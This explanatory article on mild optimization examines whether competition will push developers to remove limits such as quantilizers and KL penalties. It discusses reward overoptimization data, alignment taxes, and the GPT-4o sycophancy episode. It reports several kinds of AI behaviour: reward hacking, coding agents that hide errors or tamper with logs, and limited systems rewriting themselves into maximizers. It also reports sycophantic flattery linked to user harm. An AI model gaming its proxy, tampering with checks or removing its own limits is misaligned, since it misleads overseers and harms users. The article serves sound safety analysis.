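# Competitive pressure toward stronger optimization as an objection to mild optimization

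## What an optimization limit is and what it means for one to be competitive

Mild optimization is an approach to AI safety in which designers deliberately limit how hard a system pursues a measurable objective. They do this because the objectives people can write down or train into a machine are usually imperfect, and pursuing an imperfect objective too hard tends to produce bad results. One objection is that these limits may not last even if they work, because if an unlimited system performs better than a limited one, competing companies and states have a reason to remove the limits. Judging this objection requires fairly exact definitions, since "limit" and "competitive" can each mean several things.

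### Pursuing a proxy too hard

Suppose an education ministry wants children to learn and, because learning is hard to observe, pays schools according to test scores. At first, teachers who had neglected fractions start teaching them, and both scores and learning go up. Once the easy improvements run out, a school that still wants higher scores turns to drilling old papers, dropping music, and perhaps eventually letting pupils see the questions in advance, so scores keep rising while the children learn less.

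The test score is a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what people want. The last stage is over-optimization, in which the school pursues the proxy so hard that the score rises while the true objective falls. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The problem arises at extreme values of the proxy. In an example from *Another view of quantilizers*, a factory that makes more paperclips tends to be more useful to its owner, but one that makes an extremely high number is probably bad for the owner.

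AI systems fall into the same pattern. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several cases, including a program that learned to maximize its score in the boat-racing game Coastrunners by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, traced the whole curve in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model (a network that scores answers) in place of humans. They trained smaller proxy reward models on answers it had scored, then optimized a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score, which first rose and then fell. The set-up is artificial, since a gold model is not a person, but it let the researchers see when the gold score began to fall, which a developer who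 looks only at the proxy score cannot see.

### What mild optimization proposes

The usual illustration is Eliezer Yudkowsky's pink car, from *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. A very capable AI is asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops. A maximizer keeps going, because there is always some small chance that the job failed, and more effort would always reduce it.

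Making the goal smaller does not solve this. If the system's objective is "at least one pink car", a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success still outranks one with a 0.999 probability, and the system goes to extreme lengths for the difference. If the designer instead accepts any plan with a probability above 0.95, a mild plan qualifies, but so does an extreme plan or a plan to build a separate maximizer to do the job. So the limit has to apply to the strength of the search, not just the size of the goal. An optimization limit is any set bound on that strength, such as a cap on training steps or one of the two devices described below.

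Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a formal argument for limits in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed, misspecified objective tends towards catastrophe, while simple or even random behaviour is safe. They argue that constraining capabilities by the right amount both averts the catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes. However, a developer under competitive pressure will be tempted to overestimate how much capability is safe.

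### The quantilizer and its guarantee

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalized the idea as the quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a base policy, which is a trusted distribution of behaviour, and may depart from it only to a limited extent. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, gives the example of a base policy that models human behaviour by assigning each action the probability that a person would choose it.

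A quantilizer ranks the actions its base policy might take by their proxy scores. It keeps the top-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability, then picks one at random, in proportion to the base policy's probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore samples from the top 10%. With q = 1 the system imitates the base policy, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions the base policy might take.

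The guarantee takes two steps. Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base policy and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Actions below the cut have Q(a) = 0. The actions above it had a total probability of q and must now add up to 1, so the probability of each goes up by a factor of 1/q. (An action that straddles the cut gets a smaller increase.) For every action, then,

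Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now let h(a), which is never negative, be the harm that action a does and that the proxy misses. Multiply both sides by h(a) and add up over all actions:

Σ Q(a)·h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·h(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the right side is 1/q times the base policy's. The method is attractive because this holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

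Suppose a human trader crashes a market once in a million decisions, at a cost of $1 billion. The expected harm is then $1,000 per decision. A 0.01-quantilizer built on that trader's behaviour can raise the risk to at most one in 10,000, and the expected harm to at most $100,000 per decision. A maximizer that found the crash profitable would cause it every time.

No other strategy with the same ceiling offers a better guarantee, but this result assumes that the proxy misses only harms, not benefits. Carey proves that if the proxy can miss both without limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee and only plain imitation of the base policy keeps one. This is because hidden harms and benefits may cancel out in the base policy's average, while the top-scoring fraction may contain the harms without the benefits. The guarantee also depends on the choice of base policy, since a bound of a hundred times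 a large risk is too weak to be useful. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The performance lost at a given q depends on how good the base policy's best actions are.

### Measuring a limit in nats

Work on language models mostly uses another yardstick, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Take an output y that the new policy π produces, work out how many times likelier it has become than under the base policy π₀, take the natural logarithm, and average over the new policy's outputs:

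KL(π‖π₀) = average over y from π of ln[ π(y) / π₀(y) ].

The unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7.

Developers turn this measure into a limit during reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. They add a KL penalty, a term that charges the model for divergence from its base policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write the objective as

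maximize (average proxy score) − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where β is the price of one nat. The policy that solves this problem multiplies the base probability of each output by e^(score/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A large β keeps the model close to its base policy; as β goes to zero the highest-scoring outputs crowd out the rest. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, its effect on the gold score resembled that of stopping training early, though they caution that the finding may be sensitive to training settings.

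Ignoring any action that straddles the cutoff, a quantilizer's value on this scale is exactly ln(1/q). Every output it can produce is 1/q times as likely as it was originally, so the logarithm of that ratio is ln(1/q) for each output and therefore on average. At q = 0.01, this is 4.6 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the general rule that sampling only from a subset of outputs gives a value of minus the logarithm of the subset's original probability.

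Best-of-n sampling is closely related to quantilization. The system draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Each output has a rank u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). Ranks are uniformly distributed under the base policy, and the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence from the base policy is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n outputs, which is ln n − (n−1)/n nats. The density never exceeds n, so no output becomes more than n times as likely, and n corresponds to 1/q. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the Rényi divergence (a family of measures that includes KL), and its bounds lead to the same ceiling.

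| Quantile q | Ceiling 1/q | Quantilizer, nats | Best of n = 1/q, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Best-of-n has the lower divergence because it filters less strictly. The best of 100 draws lands in the top 1% only about 63% of the time. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when each output is very improbable, as with long texts. With only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, however large n is.

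A limit of 4.6 nats in the table means different things for different methods. A quantilizer limits how much likelier each action can become, while a KL limit applies only to an average over actions. Suppose a policy raises an action's probability from one in a million to one in ten and leaves the relative odds of everything else alone. The action is now 100,000 times likelier, but the policy has moved only about 1.1 nats. A 0.01-quantilizer is further from its base policy, at 4.6 nats, yet it could not raise that action's probability above one in 10,000. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that RL used far more KL than best-of-n, for both optimization and over-optimization, and they advise against using KL to compare the two.

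*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes fixing a KL budget in advance as the consensus recipe in research on over-optimization.

### What it means for a limit to be competitive

An alignment tax is the extra money or time a system needs, or the performance it loses, because of a safety measure. The idea came from Yudkowsky, according to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano popularized the term. The tax can be small. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) compared language models with and without a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and found only a slight loss on standard tests. But a prompt is about the easiest safety measure to add, so this result is little evidence of how large the tax would be for a KL penalty.

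*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes three senses of "competitive" that people tend to conflate. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready no later. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the alignment tax in the same way. Its concern is adoption, since a firm in a highly competitive market cannot bear a heavy tax.

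Kokotajlo's example of weak performance is impact regularization, which modifies an AI system so that it avoids having large effects on the world. This is related to mild optimization but strictly distinct from it, because it limits the system's effects rather than its effort. He suspects that it would do badly among AI advisers to rival world leaders, because such advisers need to be impactful to be of any use, but well enough in a slowly changing economy. These ratings are quick impressions, but they show that the same limit can be ruinous in one contest and harmless in another.

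Best-of-n sampling can take too much compute to be competitive. In the settings OpenAI had studied, RL could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. To get that far with best-of-n, a developer would have to generate around 60,000 answers for each one used. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly objects that quantilizers use a lot of resources for little optimization, when the same resources could go into training a bigger model for longer.

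A KL budget that depends on data can fail to be competitive on date. Aouad and colleagues derive, in a simplified model that they then check against experiments, that the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy, so each extra nat takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. A developer who respects the budget may have to wait for those comparisons while a rival who ignores it goes ahead. In the fastest race Kokotajlo imagines, the first system past some threshold improves itself and takes control, so a project that finishes 100 days late loses even if its system is twice as capable at half the price.

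How much performance a limit sacrifices also depends on which objective one measures. A limit can never improve the proxy score, since an ideal unlimited optimizer could always choose whatever the limited one chose. But it may leave performance on the true objective unchanged or even improve it, because Gao and colleagues found that true performance peaks and then falls as optimization increases. A limit is therefore more likely to hurt a firm that depends on its leaderboard rank than one whose customers notice the difference between proxy and true performance.

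There are three views on whether optimization limits can last. The objection is that competition removes them, because whoever drops them first gains an advantage that the others must match. The most directly opposed view is that limits put competitors at too small a disadvantage for anyone to bother removing them, since over-optimized products fail their users. Others accept that limits are a disadvantage and conclude that they will last only if a common rule binds every competitor at once.

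## The case that competition will remove the limits

The objection that competition removes optimization limits is a short argument, and people who disagree about it usually disagree about a particular premise. It runs as follows:

1. An optimization limit lowers a system's performance.
2. Performance decides who wins customers, funding or wars.
3. The limit is cheap to remove.
4. Most of the benefit of keeping it goes to people other than the developer.
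5. So developers under competition remove it.

Anyone who thinks that over-optimized products fail their users denies premise 1, and measurements of how much quantilizers and KL penalties reduce performance are also relevant to it. Premise 2 is about how contests work. The evidence on it includes formal models of how large a lead it takes to win a race, and whether developers and governments act as if small leads matter. Supporters of a common rule mostly accept both premises, and want to make premises 3 and 4 false by penalizing whoever removes the limits.

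### Pressure toward stronger optimizers

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *Autonomous systems are imminent* (2013). He argues that in a contest where speed matters, requiring a person to approve each new action slows the system to human speed. His economic examples are high-frequency trading, where milliseconds matter, and last-moment bidding in online auctions. He thinks the military pressure is stronger, because people die when a missile defence system reacts late. He cites a 2010 US Air Force report that predicted humans would be the weakest part of many systems by 2030. In his slides, *Positive Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he quotes a 2011 Defense Department report that made full autonomy the ultimate goal for unmanned ground vehicles.

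Omohundro's *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013) argues that autonomous systems will also be pushed toward optimization. It asks the reader to imagine designing the weapon control system of Israel's Iron Dome. Each interception uses two $50,000 missiles, while the incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and be heading for an empty field. The controller therefore has to weigh the expected harm from the rocket against the $100,000 cost of stopping it. Economists have shown that making such trade-offs consistently amounts to maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Omohundro concludes that, with lives at stake, designers will want to come as close to this as their computing power allows.

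The example suits Omohundro's conclusion unusually well because rocket damage and interceptor costs are close to what the designers care about. The designers therefore risk little over-optimization, and a controller that chose at random from its best 10% of firing plans would sometimes let through a rocket that the best plan would have stopped. Designers with a poor proxy have less reason to maximize it. Omohundro also does not think limits are hopeless. His *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), the paper behind both essays, proposes building provably safe but limited systems first and working up to powerful ones in stages.

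In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues against Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, which finds a good route and leaves the driving to the user. Gwern calls the use of such "tool AIs" a highly unstable equilibrium, because people who use agents (systems that act on their own) will outcompete those who don't. If a person takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, improving the program can at most double the system's speed. The gain from removing the person also grows as the program improves. If the person and the program each take one second, removing the person makes the system twice as fast, but if the program takes only a hundredth of a second, the system becomes 101 times as fast.

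Gwern's history of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, shows how competition can shrink the human role. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mainly picked from moves the program suggested. Around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as misclicks, that a program could exploit.

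Gwern also gives a simple proof that agents cannot do worse than tools: an agent can always decline to act, so it can do everything a tool can do and more. The same reasoning shows that a system without optimization limits can do at least as well as a limited one, but only on the proxy score. Gwern's proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. A system that over-optimizes does not learn that further optimization is unhelpful, because its proxy score keeps rising.

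Agency is also different from strength of optimization. A firm can let a quantilizer trade shares without human approval and keep its value of q the same. High-frequency trading firms have let programs trade on their own while tightly constraining what the programs may do. Gwern's example closest to an optimization limit is YouTube's recommendation system, which moved from predicting the next video to using REINFORCE, an RL algorithm. A predictor imitates what viewers already do, while RL searches for whatever recommendation scores best. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but says the pressure to adopt them will always exist.

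The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) makes the broadest claim in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He points out that natural selection does not depend on biology and operates wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet these conditions because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. He expects selection to favour systems with weaker side-constraints (rules about what a system may not do while pursuing its goal). For example, a company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous competitor tells its AI only to avoid being caught breaking it. The competitor's AI may seldom break the law, but it does better when breaking the law is profitable.

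On this account, even a small advantage is enough for unlimited systems to overtake limited ones eventually. If limited systems start with 90% of a market and unlimited ones spread 10% faster in each product generation, their shares are equal after about 23 generations. Hendrycks stresses that AI generations could become very short, perhaps minutes, once AI systems design their successors.

Hendrycks's historical evidence is weaker than his theory. He contrasts Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and whose rules engineers could inspect, with AlphaZero, which taught itself to play and is far harder to understand. Developers did give up transparency for performance, but the improvement was huge, and few of them had regarded transparency as a safety measure. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a firm would drop a deliberate safeguard for a gain of a few per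 cent. Hendrycks is also mainly concerned with selfish behaviour, such as deception and the pursuit of power. Competitive pressure against a ban on lying, which rules out certain actions, may not be equally strong against a quantile, which limits how far a system may depart from ordinary behaviour.

### Buyers, developers and states

A limit can disappear without anyone changing a setting, because buyers choose a stronger product. The developer that keeps its limit loses sales, and with them the money to train its next model. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. How much buyers also reward stronger optimization depends on whether they judge products by benchmark scores or by their own experience.

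A developer may also loosen its own limit before it has lost any customers. For example, a team a month from launch might find that its model is slightly behind a rival's on an internal test. If the team suspects that the rival has loosened its limit, even wrongly, it might lower β, the weight on the KL divergence penalty, in the next training run and see its score go up. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* gives one reason to expect a gain from loosening the limit. It conjectures that the best systems will come from using the best algorithms, objectives and training environments together, and that a safety scheme which replaces any of these will put a system at a major disadvantage. However, the essay's example is a system trained from scratch to win debates, which is a far bigger change than adding one term to the usual objective.

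For security reasons, a government can order developers to remove a limit, or build its own system without one, whatever buyers and developers prefer. Gwern describes how the US military insisted it would never use fully autonomous drones, yet by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. A government bears more of the harm from a failed weapon than a software firm bears from a bad product, because its own soldiers and citizens are at risk. But it may still judge that falling behind an enemy would be worse.

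These routes call for different protections. A public certificate that a product keeps its limit might help with buyers, but it would do nothing about a defence ministry that builds its systems in secret.

### Why an optimization limit is easy to loosen

Most safety measures are harder to remove than an optimization limit. A company that fires its safety testers can expect some of them to talk to journalists, and one that switches off a content filter soon gets complaints from users. A quantile, a KL penalty or a cap on training steps is often a single number in a configuration file. Changing that number can still require more compute. A new KL penalty weight takes effect only after more training, and going from best-of-10 to best-of-100 sampling means generating ten times as many answers. Such a limit is also as easy to restore after an accident as it was to remove.

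Buyers cannot see how strong a KL penalty a developer used in training. They see the model's answers, and halving the penalty may leave those answers looking the same or better. A developer with a strict limit therefore has trouble charging extra for it. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) studies a related problem in a model economy where profit-maximizing firms use AI both to make goods and to make more AI. If the AI systems are less than perfectly transparent, machines that distort production in favour of machines destabilize every efficient allocation. The only stable competitive outcome then pushes consumption down to catastrophic levels. The result does not transfer directly, because machines in the model promote themselves rather than over-optimize a proxy. But it supports the more general point that a market cannot reliably reward a safe design when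 buyers cannot tell it from an unsafe one.

Developers can also loosen a limit in small steps, and the arithmetic of quantilizers shows why each step looks harmless. Suppose that the base policy's proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy is wrong by 0.005 on average when the base policy acts. A quantilizer's average proxy score is then 1 − q/2. Its average error is at most 0.005/q, for the same reason that its expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. So its true score is guaranteed to be at least

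1 − q/2 − 0.005/q.

| Quantile q | Average proxy score | Guaranteed true score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| 0.09 | 0.955 | 0.899 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.875 |
| 0.02 | 0.990 | 0.740 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.495 |

The guarantee is highest at q = 0.10. Lowering q to 0.09 raises the proxy score by 0.005 and lowers the guarantee by less than 0.001, which hardly anyone would object to. At q = 0.01, the proxy score is 0.045 higher than at q = 0.10, but the guarantee has nearly halved. The true score may be much better than the guaranteed one, which makes it even harder to notice when a developer has lowered q too far.

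Researchers who work on quantilizers have noticed that there is always something to gain from letting the system optimize a little more, and that people may recognize the dangerous threshold only after crossing it. The mathematics does not show how developers could coordinate on limiting optimization power. A partial reply is that a q set by theory is less tempting to change than one picked by hand. In the example, q = 0.10 follows from the measured error of the proxy, and a developer who wanted to justify 0.01 would have to show that the error was a hundred times smaller. This helps a little with a developer who lowers q gradually, but less with a determined one, since a team under pressure can measure the error on easy cases or ignore the formula. However carefully a limit is derived, it remains tempting to bypass if it holds back the system's capabilities.

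### Systems that would remove their own limits

A limited system might also remove its own limit even without competitors. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers satisficers, agents that stop looking for improvements once their expected utility reaches a set level. An agent that maximizes the same utility function will achieve at least as much as one that satisfices, so becoming a maximizer may be the easiest way for a satisficer that can rewrite itself to reach its target.

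BruceyB, a commenter on the post, gave an example. Sally is a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips. On a game show, she gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her nine, or ten if she turns the nine down. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will take the ten, which raises her expectation to nine and meets her target. Other commenters objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no motive to become a maximizer, and that a designer could build the stopping point into the objective, so that maximizing would gain nothing.

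*Tools want to become agents* extends the idea to systems that only give advice. The best plan for almost any goal would use the most capable resource available, which is the AI itself. Gwern's similarly titled piece makes a quite different argument, in which a tool can stay exactly as its designers built it and still lose to a rival.

Quantilizers have some protection against removing their own limits, since the 1/q ceiling applies to building a maximizer as it does to any other action, but this is not very reassuring for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day. Better design might completely prevent systems from removing their own limits, but it would not solve the competitive problem, because a developer can delete the limit from even the most stable system.

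### What else has to be true

The premises do not quite establish the conclusion. Premise 1 leaves open how much performance a limit costs, and rivals also differ in their engineers, data, prices and reputation. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the frequency of a trait. Where systems keep or lack their limits from one generation to the next, it reduces to

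change in the limited systems' share = Cov(growth, limit) / average growth,

where "limit" is 1 for a system that has one and 0 for a system that does not, and "growth" is the factor by which its sales multiply. The covariance reflects everything that tends to accompany a limit. Say that two developers split a market equally, and that the careful one has better engineers and grows by 30% a year with its limit, while its rival grows by 20% without one. The limited system's share then rises from 50% to 52%, even though the limit costs it something.

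So buyers will drive limits out of a market only if the limits reduce a product's value by more than the other differences between rivals are worth. But if the careful firm could grow by 35% without its limit, it has a reason of its own to drop the limit, even while it is beating its rivals.

The conclusion also assumes that several rivals exist and are free to drop their limits. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could stop selection, and he describes a deliberately optimistic scenario in which one trustworthy company dominates the field and so decides what nearly all advanced AI is like. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* grants that a safety scheme that made AI much less competitive would still be useful if campaigners could stop people from building or deploying the unsafe alternatives, though it expects this to be hard.

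Premise 4 depends on how much of the harm the developer bears. For a quantilizer built on the trader whose rare market crashes cost $1 billion each, loosening q from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the ceiling on expected harm from $100,000 to $1 million per decision. If the harm reaches the ceiling, a firm that pays for all of it should loosen q only if that adds more than $900,000 in profit per decision. A firm that pays for 5% of the harm will loosen q for anything above $45,000, leaving other people with up to $855,000 in added expected losses per decision. A firm also can't pay out more than it owns, so its share of the harm shrinks as the possible disaster grows.

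A developer that bore the full harm might still remove the limit because it underestimated the risk or feared losing to competitors more than causing an accident. But its incentives would favour keeping the limit whenever the harm exceeded the gain. The incentive to remove limits therefore depends largely on whom an over-optimized system hurts. A market crash mostly hurts strangers, whereas a chatbot that flatters its users and pads its answers hurts paying customers, who can leave.

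## The case that limits cost little because over-optimized products fail

Even a developer that cares only about profit has a reason to limit optimization, because customers leave if training harder on a proxy makes the product worse. On this view, a rival that removes the limit falls behind, so developers will keep the limit without any law or agreement.

### Constraints that customers pay for

Chatbots are the favourite example of people who doubt that alignment taxes matter much. A language model fresh from pre-training on internet text can continue almost any document, but it is nearly useless for most commercial purposes. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. This training greatly narrows what the model will write, but it also makes the model worth paying for. The sceptics argue more generally that "capability" covers many abilities,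 and that a developer can often restrict one of them without harming the ones buyers care about. They add that buyers will give up a lot of versatility for reliability, since even a clever warehouse robot has no commercial value if it breaks more goods than it moves.

The example supports the sceptics less than it seems to. The training that constrains a chatbot is itself optimization of a proxy, so the fact that buyers clearly like constrained behaviour doesn't mean they like weak optimization.

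The argument is stronger for limits on planning horizons. In the classic story of an AI that turns the world into paperclips, the AI removes humanity because it calculates that doing so will yield more paperclips over billions of years. No company today wants plans on that scale, so forbidding them should cost companies almost nothing. As a rough illustration, if a firm discounts future profits at 10% a year and expects the same profit every year forever, profits after year 50 make up less than 1% of the total present value.

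Shorter caps look much more expensive. Profits after year 10 make up 39% of the total, and profits after the first three months make up almost 98%. A system that plans only three months ahead would still earn much of this, since a plan that works well for three months often works well for ten years too, but a rival that looks further ahead could have a real advantage. Longer planning may keep raising profits at every step from minutes to years, in which case developers will keep extending the horizon, even if going too far would lose them money. It is also unclear how to build such a cap or how safe it would be. A system with a three-month plan might still treat people as a threat if they could interfere within those three months.

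A related argument is that long-range planning gives AI systems little advantage. AI systems do best at short, well-defined tasks with quick feedback, while long-range success seems to depend less on raw intelligence. Chief executives, for example, are rarely the people with the highest IQs. But this is weak evidence, because chief executives tend to be unusually clever, companies choose them imperfectly, and experience matters. Their high pay also suggests that companies think their abilities make a large difference.

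A more serious reply is that developers may produce systems with long-term goals without meaning to. A company training an AI to write code can judge the code by reading it and asking the AI to explain its decisions, or it can run the code and reward whatever gets good results in the first hour. Running the code is usually more informative, so competition favours it. But this also rewards code that hides errors or tampers with the logs. If the company discovers the tampering a month later and trains against it, the AI may learn to stop tampering, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that the company won't discover. In the second case, the AI has a goal about what happens well after the task is over.

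Optimists argue that an over-optimized system hurts the company that has it, much as an accountant who falsified the books would, and that companies spend money to avoid such harm. Pessimists argue that a company can usually retrain a system until the visible problem goes away, without finding out why it arose. Each company has good reason to do this, just as each patient has good reason to take an antibiotic, even if the combined result is harmful. Both sides agree that companies will fix what hurts their own business, but they disagree about how much of the damage that includes.

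### Where a self-interested developer stops

The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to their language-model experiments makes it possible to work through this disagreement with numbers. For best-of-n sampling, they found that the true score follows

true value = d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, a is how quickly performance improves at first, and b is how quickly over-optimization sets in. They chose this formula using up to 1,000 samples per answer (about 6 nats), then correctly predicted what would happen with up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). For RL, a formula with log d in place of the second d fitted better.

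The same pattern appears in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure true performance. It found that the RL formula fitted these methods well, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a = 1 and b = 0.1. The value to customers is then d − 0.1d², which peaks at d = 5, where its slope, 1 − 0.2d, reaches zero. A developer whose customers can judge the product accurately stops there without being told to. This example goes well beyond the tested range, since d = 5 is 25 nats.

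Now suppose the system also causes 0.6d of harm to people who neither make nor buy it. The net value to everyone is then 0.4d − 0.1d², which is highest at d = 2.

| d | Value to customers | Harm to outsiders | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | −3.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 6.0 | −6.0 |

At d = 5 the developer has limited itself as the sceptics predict, but the world would still be better off without the product. Going back to d = 2 would reduce the product's value to customers by 0.9, or 36%, which is a large sacrifice for a firm to make alone. But the curve is nearly flat around its peak, so moving from 5 to 4 reduces that value by only 4% while removing a fifth of the harm. The sceptics are therefore right that modest limits near the developer's own stopping point sacrifice little, even when outsiders are at risk.

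If the developer has to pay for a fraction s of the harm, its best stopping point is d = 5 − 3s. Paying for 5% of the harm lowers that point only from 5 to 4.85, and the developer stops at 2 only if it pays for all of the harm.

The argument so far assumes that customers know how good the product is. If they see only the proxy score, and that score equals d, a developer gains sales with every increase and has no reason to stop at d = 5. The problem remains even if customers are only partly fooled. If their impression of a product is an equal mix of its proxy score and its true value, that impression equals d − 0.05d², and the developer stops at d = 10, where the product is worthless to customers. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores appear to keep growing roughly in line with d, so a leaderboard built on such a proxy would not show the decline in true value.

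A developer can also compete by improving its proxy. In the example, halving b moves the peak from d = 5 to d = 10 and doubles the best achievable value from 2.5 to 5. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more preference data improved true scores, although data made little difference below about 2,000 comparisons. They also found that a language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, and that the two models' true scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If this holds for much larger models, their developers have less to gain from loosening a limit, but two model sizes are weak evidence that it does.

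The example suggests that markets will correct over-optimization that customers notice and can trace to the product, but will do much less about harm that is delayed, hidden or borne by other people. Markets should fairly easily correct a coding model that passes a test by special-casing the expected answers, because the programmer soon finds that the code doesn't work. Flattery is harder to correct because the person it harms may enjoy it.

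### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it conspicuously sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Along with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The result looks like over-optimization because user approval went up while the quality of the advice went down, although OpenAI had changed the proxy rather than loosened a KL penalty or a quantile.

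OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly missed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Users were also more likely to come back daily to this version, which staff called HH, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), whose New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought HH felt off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could block a launch, and it released the update because the user data was good.

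OpenAI had gone past the peak, and market pressure led it to retreat within days. It finished the release on Friday 25 April. Its most vocal users immediately began to complain, and it lost some of its reputation. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version. It also promised to treat sycophancy as a reason to block future launches, even when user tests look good.

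OpenAI retreated only as far as GG, which was itself one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. GG remained the default for months. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reports don't establish how many of these crises would have happened anyway, but sales figures are bad at detecting this kind of harm. OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people, and the company could lose all of them without noticing a change in its revenue.

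A product can serve its heaviest users worst. In a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This could be because lonely or distressed people talk to chatbots more, not because chatbots make them worse. Either way, a developer that treats frequent use as a sign of satisfaction will count some of its worst results as successes. Laws on engagement-optimized feeds respond to a similar problem in social media.

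GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and better at recognizing users in distress. Some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI was under more competitive pressure than ever. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is hard to reconcile with another of the sceptics' arguments, that a few large and cautious companies will dominate AI and have enough slack to absorb a small alignment tax.

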